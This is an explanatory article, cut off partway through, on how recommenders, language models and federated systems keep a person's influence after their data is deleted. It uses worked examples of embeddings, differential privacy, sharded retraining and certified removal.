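# What personalised and adaptive AI models retain after personal data is deleted

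## What can remain after personal data is deleted

Video feeds, online shops, search engines and AI assistants keep records of what their users do. Their operators use those records to build models, which are programs that predict what a person will watch, buy or ask for next. Most of these services let people delete their records, and in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to demand it. Deletion removes the records from a database, but they can still influence a model that was trained on them. For about a decade, computer scientists and lawyers have been trying to establish how much of that influence remains, where it is stored and whether it can be removed.

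Ruth, an invented user, has an account on a short-video app. In March a friend sends her a clip about betting on football. She searches for more, and for six weeks she watches betting videos most evenings. The app's recommender system, the software that picks and orders the videos in her feed, starts to classify her as a likely gambler and shows her more tipsters and bookmakers' promotions. In May she has had enough and deletes her whole watch and search history in the app's settings.

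A video feed can adapt to a user's viewing habits within an afternoon. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on TikTok. One account searched for sports betting, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its main feed, playing the betting videos to the end and skipping the rest. Betting made up 89 of those 200 videos, compared with three for an account that skipped everything.

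### From record to feed

Ruth's history begins as raw data, the records that a service collects from or about a person. Each video she watches adds a row with the time and the number of seconds she watched. The app condenses these rows into features, numbers that summarise behaviour in a form a model can use, such as the share of her viewing time in the past month that went to betting. The system then uses the features to draw inferences, which are conclusions about a person that the person never told it. Ruth never typed that she gambles, but the app labelled her "likely gambler". In *Algorithms that Remember*, a paper on whether a model can itself count as personal data, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) point out that ordinary records can yield sensitive facts about a person's health in this way.

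Much of what the system holds about Ruth has no readable label. It stores an embedding for her, which is a list of numbers that represents a user, an item or a text, learned so that similar things get similar lists. No single number in Ruth's list means "gambling", but after six weeks the list is close to those of other people who watch betting videos, and the app recommends videos whose lists are close to hers.

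A recommender's embeddings are among its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs. During training, the system repeatedly predicts what users did, compares the predictions with the records, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Ruth's embedding represents only her, but her evening viewing also changes the embeddings of the videos she watched, which help determine what the app recommends to other users. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) describes this spread as typical of recommenders, where changing one data point can alter the recommendations for several users.

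The app's recommender is a personalised model, because its outputs depend on a stored representation of the individual user, and an adaptive model, because it keeps updating from new data while in use. When Ruth reacts to her feed, her reaction becomes a new record for the next update. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, measured how long the effects of such reactions can last. A video platform gave a temporary ranking boost, between 1 and 5 a.m., to clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Among the randomly chosen users who got the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers' explanation, which fits the platform's logs, is that people's responses showed a stronger taste for celebrity videos than the system had estimated,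 and that it then served more of them.

Ruth's delete button acts only on the first link in this chain unless the app's engineers have built it to act on the later ones too.

| Stage | What the app holds in May | After Ruth deletes her history |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Rows of videos and searches | Gone |
| Feature | Share of viewing time spent on betting | Goes if the app recalculates it; any saved copy stays |
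| Inference and embedding | "Likely gambler"; her list of numbers | Stay until the app clears or recalculates them |
| Shared parameters | Small shifts in the lists for videos and in the rest of the model | Stay until the app retrains or alters the model |
| Output | Feeds already served, scores already passed on | Stays |
| New data | Likes, follows and advert clicks that the betting feed prompted | Stays wherever the app files it outside the watch history |

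On its help page *Manage your recommendations and search results*, YouTube says only that removing a video from a user's history "may reduce the chance of similar recommendations in the future". The page lists likes and other Google activity as other sources of recommendations. In *Delete Means Delete?*, an essay on Canadian privacy law, Pandya writes that ordinary deletion can generally remove an AI assistant's training records, chat histories and saved memories, but that the patterns in the model's parameters remain.

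### Three meanings of forgetting

Someone who asks a service to forget her may be asking it to delete the record, to remove the record's influence, or to lose the ability to infer the same thing again. The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) uses "erasure" for removing or disabling access to stored data and "unlearning" for a deliberate attempt to remove or limit the data's influence on a model. It uses "forgetting" as the umbrella term for every way information becomes unavailable, including a decision never to collect it.

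By the end of May, Ruth's record has been deleted, but its influence on the model remains. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) explain in *Descent-to-Delete* that removing a person's rows from a database may keep them out of future models but does not change existing ones. Even future models can be affected if a company uses an old model as an input when it builds the next one. For *ERASE*, a set of standard tests for deletion from recommenders, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose systems serve millions of users. The team leaders said that deletion requests take effect in the model only when the company next retrains it, which happens weekly or monthly.

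Suppose the app retrains its model from scratch in June without Ruth's data, so her data has no influence on the new parameters. She then comes back, watches match highlights late at night and follows two football pundits. Thousands of other people in the training data had those habits and also watched betting videos, so the model places her near them and again rates her a likely gambler.

Zhou, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *TRU*, measured a similar effect on a dataset of clothing purchases from Amazon. They retrained two recommenders without the data of a group of deleted users and counted how often items linked to those users still appeared in people's top 20 recommendations. The count fell by 12.4 per cent in one recommender, from 6,604 to 5,784, and by 18.3 per cent in the other. The deleted users had supplied less than a tenth of the activity around most of those items, and the remaining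 customers kept them popular. The study counted items rather than conclusions about the deleted users, but the cause is the same as in Ruth's case.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that removal works on discrete pieces of data, by keeping them out of the training set before training starts, and that it cannot single out a pattern a model has learned across many records. In the paper's example, the developer of an image-generation model could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the model might still produce something that looks like him.

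To end the inference itself, the app would have to act on something other than Ruth's data. It could stop computing a gambling score for anyone, or it could keep the score and filter betting videos out of her feed. The second option is suppression, which stops a model from showing something without removing it from the model. Suppression needs neither of the other two kinds of forgetting, so the app could keep every row from March and leave the model as it was. Ruth could not tell from her feed whether the app had done this or had forgotten completely.

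### The never-exposed model

To judge whether deleted data still influences a model, researchers usually compare the model with the never-exposed model, the one that would exist had the data never been used. D is all the training data, F is the forget set (the data to be removed, here Ruth's rows) and A is the training procedure. The app currently runs A(D). Retraining on the retain set, which is everything in D except F, gives A(D ∖ F), and researchers normally treat that as the never-exposed model. Residual influence is any difference in a system's behaviour that exists because of the deleted data.

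The standard requires only that Ruth's data make no difference to the model's prediction about whether she gambles. The model can still contain information about gambling, and can even still predict that Ruth gambles.

Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, so A(D ∖ F) is a range of possible models with a probability for each. Erasure is exact when altering the original model produces each possible model with that same probability. Neel and colleagues distinguish a test of everything the company stores from a weaker test of only the outputs it makes public. A company could pass the weaker test while keeping a hidden internal state that still depends on Ruth's rows.

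Almost nobody sees a never-exposed model, and the first reason is the time and money that retraining takes. Practitioners told Lubitzsch and colleagues in interviews that fully retraining a recommender can take up to a day, and Bogen and colleagues call the expense often prohibitive for the largest generative models. If a company could retrain quickly and inexpensively every time somebody asked for deletion, it would put the model trained without Ruth's data into service, and there would be no other model to compare with it.

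Comparing an altered model with a single retrained one is not enough either. As Lubitzsch and colleagues note, two runs on identical data can produce very different models, so a large distance between the two doesn't show that the deleted data still has an influence. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) therefore compares two groups of models trained from different random starting points, one group with the deleted period and one without it. This takes the code, the data and many training runs, none of which Ruth has, so realistically only the model's owner or an appointed auditor could do it. Testing without retrained models as a reference is risky. In *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), an audit of unlearning in language models, exact retraining exposed a faulty comparison in a test for whether records had been in the training data.

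Even when researchers have the retrained models, they may not be able to detect the difference. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models for a stress test in which they left out one known example at a time. They then used a standard statistical test to try to detect the missing example from a model's responses, and the test missed many of the deletions. For 7.8 per cent of the examples, the researchers could detect the deletion only by examining the model's internal activity, beyond the part that produces its answers. For others, they could not detect it at all.

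Retraining does not fully remove a person's influence from an adaptive system, because the system contains a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data it is next trained on. Because Ruth watched certain betting channels, the app showed them to other people, and some of those people clicked. Their clicks are their own data and stay in the retain set, but some would not have happened if Ruth had never watched. A model retrained without her rows therefore still differs a little from the one that would exist if she had never watched. Nobody can train that second model, because there is no record of what other people would have clicked that spring without her influence.

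Kaplan and colleagues recorded the traffic that one TikTok account had sent and replayed it from new accounts, creating copies with identical viewing histories. The copies' feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's, and the researchers could then treat each copy differently and observe the effects. This method isolates what the service holds about one account. However, it cannot show how an account's data changed the shared model's parameters, because all the copies draw on the same model.

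### Where influence survives, and when it does harm

After Ruth's data is deleted, the effects of her six weeks of use can remain in the model's parameters. They can also remain in a summary that an AI assistant saved, such as "interested in football betting" after she asked it about odds. Data that the app collected later can reflect them too, because her history had already shaped the feed that the data came from. The effects can also persist in other models, such as an advertising model built on the first model's scores, and in decisions that someone has already made. Writers on the subject call the trace that data leaves in a model an "algorithmic shadow", and they call consequences that outlast the model itself an "algorithmic imprint". The app can also show Ruth the same feed again using patterns learned from other people, even if nothing of hers has survived.

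The most obvious harm is continued exposure to unwanted content. Someone who is trying to stop gambling might delete her history and still see betting videos every night. Kaplan and colleagues cite research that links sports betting to gambling disorder, with worse consequences among younger people, and online betting to higher rates of addiction than betting at a casino. Inferences can also do harm when no video appears. The label could be wrong because Ruth was writing an essay on gambling advertising; YouTube advises people to switch off their history while they research a school project that doesn't interest them personally. The label could also be right but describe something she has told no one.

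It is worse when somebody uses the inference against her. A bookmaker that pays to reach likely gamblers late at night, when they find it hardest to say no, is targeting a weakness, and a more accurate inference makes this more effective. If a lender or an insurer gets the label, it may refuse Ruth or charge her more without her learning that the label came from a few weeks of videos, which she could have explained if anyone had asked.

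Much residual influence does none of this. Her viewing also helped, very slightly, to teach the model that people watch more football clips on Saturdays. That counts as residual influence under the definition above, but it leaves nobody worse off. Whether she can still object depends on what one thinks deletion is for. Pandya holds that it protects a person's control over the use of her information, and he asks whether a company should keep benefiting from that information after she has asked for its removal. He wants companies to take reasonable steps to reduce the influence, keep the original data out of future training and be open about what remains, but even he does not call for perfect forgetting.

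Harm can also occur when the deleted data no longer influences the model. One test by Lubitzsch and colleagues looks at people who want a sensitive kind of product removed from their recommendations, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction. It measures the share of them who still get such a product in their top 20. On a dataset of food reviews, one unlearning method brought that share about 18 percentage points below the level after full retraining. The retrained model, which had never seen the deleted records, was therefore still recommending sensitive products to at least 18 per cent of the people who had asked not to see them.

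## How a person's data changes a model's parameters

Ruth's viewing shifts the embeddings of betting videos, and these shifts are easiest to follow in matrix factorisation, a simple and long-established recommender design.

A video service's viewing data can be arranged in a grid with a row for every user and a column for every video. Most cells are empty because each user watches only a small fraction of the videos. Matrix factorisation fills in the empty cells by giving every user and every video a short list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. It predicts the score in each cell by taking the dot product of that user's and that video's vectors, which means multiplying the first numbers together, the second numbers together and so on, then adding up the results.

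### One training step

Write u for Ruth's vector, v for the video's, and r for the score the app observed, which is 1 if she watched to the end. The error in the prediction is

e = r − u · v

and training moves both vectors a little in the direction that shrinks the square of that error:

v ← v + η e u

u ← u + η e v

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Most working systems also have a regularisation term, which pulls the parameters towards zero, but this example leaves it out.

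Suppose Ruth's vector is (1.0, 0.5), the video's is (0.2, 0.4) and the learning rate is 0.1. The prediction is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the error is 0.6. The video's vector changes by 0.1 × 0.6 × (1.0, 0.5) = (0.06, 0.03), to (0.26, 0.43). Ruth's vector changes to (1.012, 0.524).

Nadia, a second invented user, has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and has never seen the video. Before Ruth watched it, Nadia's predicted score for it was 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. Afterwards it is 0.234 + 0.043 = 0.277, and the video moves up her feed. The rise of 0.057 equals the learning rate times Ruth's error times the dot product of the two women's vectors. Ruth's viewing therefore has the most effect on the feeds of people like her. A user with the vector (−0.5, 1.0), whose dot product with Ruth's is zero, would see no change.

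When Ruth leaves, the app erases her rows and her vector, but the video's vector is still (0.26, 0.43) and Nadia's score is still 0.277. Nothing in the stored numbers shows that 0.06 of the 0.26 came from Ruth's data.

If the app had logged the step, its engineers could subtract it, but that works only if no training has happened since. Suppose Nadia watches the video next. The model's error for her is 0.723, instead of the 0.78 it would have been without Ruth's data, so her vector and the video's both move by slightly different amounts. Subtracting (0.06, 0.03) afterwards leaves the video at about (0.265, 0.407), whereas it would be at (0.270, 0.408) in a model that had never used Ruth's data. The gap is tiny, but Nadia's altered vector affects the updates for every later video she watches, and a real system takes many millions of such steps, so removing Ruth's influence requires retraining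 or machine unlearning.

### Memorising a record and learning a pattern

A video with a million viewers is updated by all of them, so its vector would end up almost the same without Ruth. But suppose she is the only person who ever watched a certain tipster's clip, and that the clip's vector started at (0, 0). The first prediction is 0, the error is 1, and the clip's vector becomes (0.1, 0.05), a tenth of Ruth's. If the app deletes Ruth's vector but keeps the clip's, it still holds a scaled-down copy of hers.

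The clip's vector is an example of memorisation, in which the parameters hold something specific to one record that the model would not have learned without that record. Generalisation means learning a pattern that also applies to records the model has never processed. Ruth's data may have contributed to both, and both count as residual influence, but only memorisation leaves much that anyone could trace to her. Her share of a general pattern is usually too small to find, because the model would have learned nearly the same pattern from other people's data.

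Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, separated the two in an experiment with image classifiers. Many participants jointly trained each classifier, once with a particular participant and once without. The researchers then measured each version's accuracy on a test set that nobody had trained on and on that participant's own training images.

| Image collection | Test images, without → with the participant | Participant's own images, without → with |
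|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 79.4% → 78.7% | 76.8% → 87.0% |
| Aircraft | 68.5% → 68.8% | 66.0% → 90.0% |
| Birds | 69.4% → 70.7% | 68.0% → 99.5% |

Training with the participant's data hardly changed accuracy on the test images, but it raised accuracy on the participant's own images by 10 to 31 points. When the researchers gave the participants very different mixes of images, that rise was 26 to 29 points. Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, exploits gaps of this kind. An engineer who looked only at test accuracy would miss the participant's effect on the model.

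### What an embedding gives away

Ruth deleted her history but kept her account, so the app still has her vector. A simple program can infer things from it that she never entered.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, reran an earlier study of this problem. They trained two kinds of recommender on three datasets, two of film ratings and one of music listening. The recommenders received user IDs, item IDs and ratings, while the users' genders were kept in a separate file. To simulate an attack, they trained a small neural network and a set of decision trees to predict gender from the users' embeddings. The predictions were correct 60 to 76 per cent of the time.

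Accuracy can mislead here, because on a service where most users are men, an attacker can score well by always answering "man". The study also reports the AUC, which avoids this problem by measuring the chance that the attacker gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. Blind guessing yields 0.5, and the strongest attack, on the larger film dataset, reached 0.83. That leaves much doubt about any one person's gender, but it would be enough for an advertiser who wants to reach mostly women. The experiment covered only gender, but an attacker could try the same method on any attribute, given the embeddings and enough users for whom that attribute is already known.

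The same study shows how hard it is to tell when such information has gone. One method it tested altered the embeddings so that users of different genders would look alike. On the smaller film dataset, the neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 66 to 50 per cent, but the decision trees' accuracy rose from 65 to 99 per cent. Presumably the alteration introduced a new pattern that separated the two groups, which the trees could detect and the network could not. Testing with the neural network alone would have made the method look successful.

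### Personal facts in language models

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make the next word in a text more probable. Whatever the model retains about a person is spread across those parameters, not stored in a separate row or vector for that person. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) set out to measure how much a model retains about a named individual, as anyone would have to do before asking for that information to be removed.

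He picked 200 people from Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, half of them prominent online and half obscure. For each person, he took five kinds of fact: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. He wrote each fact as a sentence in eleven wordings and compared the true answer with 100 false ones to see which the model assigned the highest probability.

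A high probability alone proves little. A model may rate "Jane Doe is a teacher" as likely because many people are teachers, or "was born in Kraków" as likely because the surname sounds Polish. Staufer therefore compared each sentence with versions in which he had scrambled the name, such as "Enaj Doe". His measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower the more probable the model makes a sentence, and at the settings he used the score for each answer works out as

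score = average NLL with scrambled names − NLL with the real name

An answer scores highly if it is more probable with the person's real name than with a lookalike name. Subtracting the lookalike result is meant to remove the general pattern and leave what the model has learned about this person.

He tested fifteen models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. Under a strict measure, which scores how consistently a model ranks the true answer first across the wordings, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 38.8 per cent for the well-known people and 22.4 per cent for the obscure ones. Under a lenient measure, where one successful wording is enough, the score for the well-known people passed 80 per cent for every kind of fact. The lenient measure seems closer to what Ruth would care about, since a stranger can ask the same question in several ways.

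Larger models did not always score higher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 18.7 per cent for obscure people, lower than the 8-billion-parameter one, though larger models tended to hold the facts they had more firmly. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 6.9 per cent and produced no facts for 46 of the 100 obscure people. Staufer suggests that its developer may have filtered the training text or removed duplicates from it, and he cites earlier work in which removing duplicates cut memorisation substantially.

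These percentages are probably a poor guide to how much a model holds about someone like Ruth. Even the obscure people in the test had Wikidata entries, and Ruth has none. Scrambling a name may also remove its national associations, so some correct answers about citizenship or language could still be guesses based on the real name. The test also ranks answers that the researcher supplies, which is easier than getting a model to generate them.

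Language models can also infer personal traits from a piece of writing they are given. Staufer cites a 2023 study in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender or income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85 per cent accuracy. This ability comes from patterns in other people's text, so deleting the writer's own data from the training set would barely affect it.

### Learning without collecting the data

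In federated learning, people's devices train the model on their raw data and send the company only the resulting changes to the model. Because the company never collects people's histories, it would seem to have nothing to delete. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021), a long survey, is the standard reference. When it was written, Google was already using the method for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for the QuickType keyboard on iPhones.

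Training runs in rounds. The server selects some of the available phones, typically 50 to 5,000, and sends them the current model. Each phone trains that model on its own data for a few steps and returns an update. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging, applies the result to the shared model, and starts the next round with other phones. Training may take 500 to 10,000 rounds.

Ruth's phone would itself do the arithmetic from the worked example and send back (0.06, 0.03) for the betting video. The server never receives her watch history, but her data still changes the video's vector through the same calculation. If 100 phones take part in the round and none of the others has data on that video, averaging reduces the change in that round to (0.0006, 0.0003). Clearing her phone later does not change the shared model.

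Ruth's update can also reveal information about her. Kairouz and colleagues point out that an update contains no more information about a user than the raw data does, and typically much less, but that the basic method still offers "no formal guarantee of privacy". Someone who has the previous model and one user's update can sometimes reconstruct a training example. A phone's data usually changes only the vectors of items its owner has interacted with, so a change in this video's vector indicates that Ruth watched it. A server that has the video's old vector and the learning rate can also solve the update rule for her user vector, on the assumption that she watched to the end. Only two vectors fit, (1.5, 0.75) and the true one, (1.0, 0.5).

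Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, prevents that calculation by showing the server only the sum of many phones' updates. The server still uses that sum to update the model, so Ruth's contribution to the parameters is the same as it would have been without the technique.

The survey leaves legal questions aside and criticises the basic method for what can leak during training and from the finished model. Another experiment by Romandini and colleagues tested what happens after a participant leaves. They simulated 500 participants, about 20 of whom took part in each round, and removed one halfway through a run of 100 rounds. When everyone held a similar mix of images, the departed participant's influence was still visible in the model's answers at the end, 50 rounds later. But when the mixes differed sharply, the measurements matched those of a model trained without that participant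 within a few rounds of the removal.

A likely reason is that when data is very uneven, each round pulls the model hard towards whoever is taking part and overwrites what it learned from earlier participants. These models were image classifiers. In a recommender, nobody else's viewing overwrites the vector of an obscure clip that only Ruth watches, so her influence might not fade as quickly, even though people's viewing habits also differ a great deal.

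### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy sets the limit before training starts. It is a mathematical cap on how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation, and it takes effect whether or not that person ever asks for deletion. As before, let A be the training procedure and D all the training data. Let D′ be the same data without any of Ruth's records. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

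P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped, for every person who could be in Ruth's place. A(D′) is the never-exposed model, so the formula directly limits how far the real model can differ from it. The smaller ε is, the tighter the limit. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

For example, S could be all the models that would put a certain tipster in the top 20 for late-night football fans. If training without Ruth's data produces such a model 10 per cent of the time, then, ignoring δ, an ε of 0.1 means that adding her data can raise the probability to at most 11 per cent. With an ε of 1, the limit is 27 per cent. With an ε of 3, the formula gives a limit of about 200 per cent, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's claim to use differential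 privacy unless it also states its ε.

The protection also depends on what the company counts as one unit of data. Many guarantees cover a single record, but Ruth produced hundreds of records in six weeks. A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records. Kairouz and colleagues describe the stronger, user-level version, in which D and D′ differ by everything that one person contributed. A cap on what remains after Ruth deletes her whole history has to be user-level.

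Training reaches the cap in two steps. First, the server shortens, or clips, any person's update that is longer than a fixed limit. Ruth's update of (0.06, 0.03) has a length of 0.067, so a limit of 0.05 shrinks it to about (0.045, 0.022). If a user who watches betting videos all day produces an update a hundred times as long, the server cuts that to 0.05 too. Then the server sums the clipped updates and adds random noise on the scale of the clipping limit, enough to mask whether any one of them was included.

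The loss of accuracy comes from the noise. If 1,000 people's updates all point the same way, their sum has a length of 50, and noise of about 0.05 on each of two numbers is trivial. But a model with a million parameters receives noise on every one, and the combined length of that noise is about 0.05 × √1,000,000, which is also 50. The service then needs far more users, or a looser ε, before the pattern stands out. Kairouz and colleagues warn that even a moderate level of protection can greatly reduce accuracy if the dataset isn't large enough.

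Accuracy falls further when people don't trust the server to add the noise and have their phones do it instead. For the simple task of estimating how many people hold each item on a list, the survey reports that the error is roughly constant if a trusted server adds the noise, but grows with the square root of the number of users if each phone does. With a million users, that is an error on the order of a thousand people, ignoring constants and logarithms. It would hardly matter for a hit video, but it would be larger than the true count for a clip with 200 viewers. In general, accuracy falls most for rare tastes, because clipping and noise suppress whatever only a few people's data supports. The survey cites evidence that minority groups see the largest loss of accuracy.

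The cap applies only to what passes through the noisy computation. Ruth's own vector has to depend heavily on her data to personalise her feed, so the app must still delete or reset it separately. The cap also does not prevent the app from rating her a likely gambler based on other people's habits.

Each time an adaptive model is updated on the same person's data, the protection weakens. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of the updates add up. If an app retrains every week on Ruth's data with an ε of 0.1, the total after a year is 5.2, and e^5.2 is about 180. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but Kairouz and colleagues still conclude that a service that wants both privacy and accuracy must update its model less often.

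## Retraining and machine unlearning

Differential privacy limits Ruth's influence on the model but doesn't eliminate it, because a model that nobody's data could influence would learn nothing. To remove her influence completely, the app has to act after she deletes her history. The surest way is to discard the model and train a new one on everybody else's data.

In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report for the European Data Protection Board, Shrishak describes retraining a model without the deleted data as the method that implements the right to erasure effectively. It works for any kind of model, and the company doesn't have to work out how the deleted data affected the parameters. However, the company must have kept the rest of its training data.

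Retraining is slow and expensive. In their ERASE tests, Lubitzsch and colleagues retrained nine kinds of recommender, and the average training time ranged from 78 minutes to the one-day limit. If an app's model takes a day to train and 50 people a day ask for deletion, the app would need to run 50 training runs at once to handle each request separately. Companies save up the requests instead. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon Prime fully retrains its recommender about once a week and Tencent about once a month. Machine unlearning aims to produce the same or nearly the same result faster and at lower cost.

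### Training in shards

One approach organises training so that each person's data reaches only a small part of the model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, call their version SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated.

The app divides its users at random into, say, 20 groups called shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information exchanged between models. To make a prediction, the app runs all 20 models and combines their answers by majority vote or averaging. When Ruth deletes her viewing history, the app removes her rows from her shard and retrains that one model. Her data never influenced the other 19, so the result is exact, and the app has retrained on at most 5 per cent of the data.

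Slicing saves more time within the shard. The app divides each shard into, say, 50 slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a copy of the parameters, then continues training on the first two slices and saves another copy, and so on through all 50. If Ruth's rows are in slice 40, the app reloads the copy saved after slice 39 and repeats only the last 11 steps. The later steps use more data and take longer, so an average deletion still repeats about two thirds of the shard's training. Slicing also requires more storage, since 20 shards of 50 slices produce 1,000 saved copies.

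The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If 20 people in random shards ask for deletion, some of them will share a shard, and the expected number of shards affected is

20 × (1 − 0.95^20) ≈ 12.8

The app then has to retrain about 13 of its 20 models. With 60 requests, it has to retrain about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding stops saving time at about that point, when requests outnumber shards three to one. The calculation also assumes that all of a person's data is in one shard. If the app had scattered Ruth's hundreds of rows at random, her request alone would affect every shard.

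Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards and 50 slices. It handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. But on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. The share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's five best guesses also fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model had too few examples of each category. Starting from a network already trained on other images reduced this drop to about two points.

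Recommenders suffer from the same shortage of examples, because they work by comparing people with one another. Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *Obliviate* that sharding weakens this collaborative learning. Putting Ruth and Nadia in different shards keeps Ruth's viewing out of the model that learns Nadia's tastes, but that model also can't learn from what the two have in common. The app must also adopt sharding before training, since it can't divide up an existing model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee holds only if people's deletion requests don't depend on what the model has shown them.

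Some simpler recommenders need none of this. A nearest-neighbour recommender searches the stored records for the customers most similar to Ruth and suggests what they bought, so deleting a record removes its influence almost at once. ERASE includes one such recommender as a baseline. On grocery orders from the delivery service Instacart, its top 20 suggestions contained 33.8 per cent of what customers bought next, compared with 32.6 per cent for the best neural recommender after retraining. On data from the retail analytics company Dunnhumby, its suggestions contained 4.3 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for the best neural recommender. A grocery service might lose little by choosing the simpler design, but each service needs its own comparison.

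### Certified removal

Approximate unlearning alters the trained model directly and allows a small difference from retraining. The distance between the two models' parameters can be a misleading measure of that difference. Only Ruth watched the tipster's clip, so its vector would have stayed at (0, 0) without her. If an edit shrinks the vector from (0.1, 0.05) to (0.001, 0.0005), the model is very close to the never-exposed one, but anyone who inspects it can still tell that somebody watched the clip, and the vector still points in the same direction as Ruth's.

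Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, give a similar example and propose a stricter standard based on probabilities. They define it for a single record, and He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, restate it for a whole forget set. A removal method M achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set S of possible models,

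P(M(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D ∖ F) ∈ S) + δ

P(A(D ∖ F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) + δ

As before, A is the training procedure, D is all the training data and F is the forget set, so A(D) is the model in use and A(D ∖ F) is the retrained one. M takes the model in use, the data and the forget set, and produces the altered model. The first line limits how much more likely the altered model is to fall into S than a retrained one, and the second sets the same limit in the other direction. Both limits must hold for every dataset and forget set.

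ε again limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ allows for rare failures. If both are zero, the probabilities are equal and the removal is exact. Suppose instead that ε is 1 and δ is negligible, and that a snooper thinks it equally likely that the app trained on Ruth's data and removed it or never used it. Seeing the altered model can then raise his confidence in either answer from 50 to at most 73 per cent. Guo and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 in several of their experiments.

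The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it compares different things. Differential privacy limits Ruth's influence on the original model, while certified removal allows her to influence it heavily as long as the app can remove that influence afterwards. A differentially private model meets the certified removal standard without a removal step, at least for as many deletions as its guarantee covers.

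### Removing a record with a Newton update

Guo and colleagues' method estimates the parameter values that training would have produced without the record, and changes the model's parameters to those values. Suppose the app's model has only one parameter, w, which is its prediction of how many minutes each person will spend on a clip. Ruth watched for 9 minutes, and two other people watched for 2 and 4. Training minimises the loss, a measure of total error, which here is half the sum of the squared errors. The loss is lowest when w is the average, 5.

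At w = 5, each record pulls on the parameter with a slope, or gradient, of w minus the minutes watched. The three gradients are 3, 1 and −4. They add up to zero, which is why training stopped there. Without Ruth's record, the remaining gradients add up to 4, so 5 is no longer the best value. To find how far to move, the method divides by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as w changes. Each record contributes 1, so the two that remain give a curvature of 2. The new value is

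5 + (−4)/2 = 3

which is the average of 2 and 4, just as retraining would give. For a model with many parameters, the same step is

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the list of trained parameters, and Δ is the gradient of the loss on the deleted record. H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The correction H⁻¹Δ is called the record's influence function, and applying it to w* is a Newton update.

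The step is exact in the example because the curvature is constant. In logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome such as whether someone will finish a clip, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the step lands slightly off target. A small gradient is left over, and it may contain information about Ruth. Guo and colleagues prove that its length is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

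where n is the number of records, C the largest gradient one record can have, γ a limit on how fast the curvature changes and λ the strength of the regularisation. The leftover shrinks as the dataset grows.

The method adds a random tilt to the loss during the original training to hide what remains after a deletion. Someone who finds a small unexplained gradient can't tell whether it comes from the tilt or from an imperfect deletion. Each deletion adds to the leftover gradient, and the company has to retrain the model once the total passes a limit that depends on the size of the tilt. A larger tilt permits more deletions but makes the model less accurate.

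In a test on a million photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes, a deletion took 0.48 seconds and training took 124 seconds. The model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, but allowing for that many lowered its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Unusual records were harder to remove. In a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits needed the largest corrections because they had influenced the parameters most. Deleting the data of a viewer with rare tastes would probably use up more of the deletion limit than deleting a typical viewer's data.

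### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks

The proof requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, with regularisation that gives it a single lowest point. Retraining then always ends at that point, and the curvature gives its approximate location.

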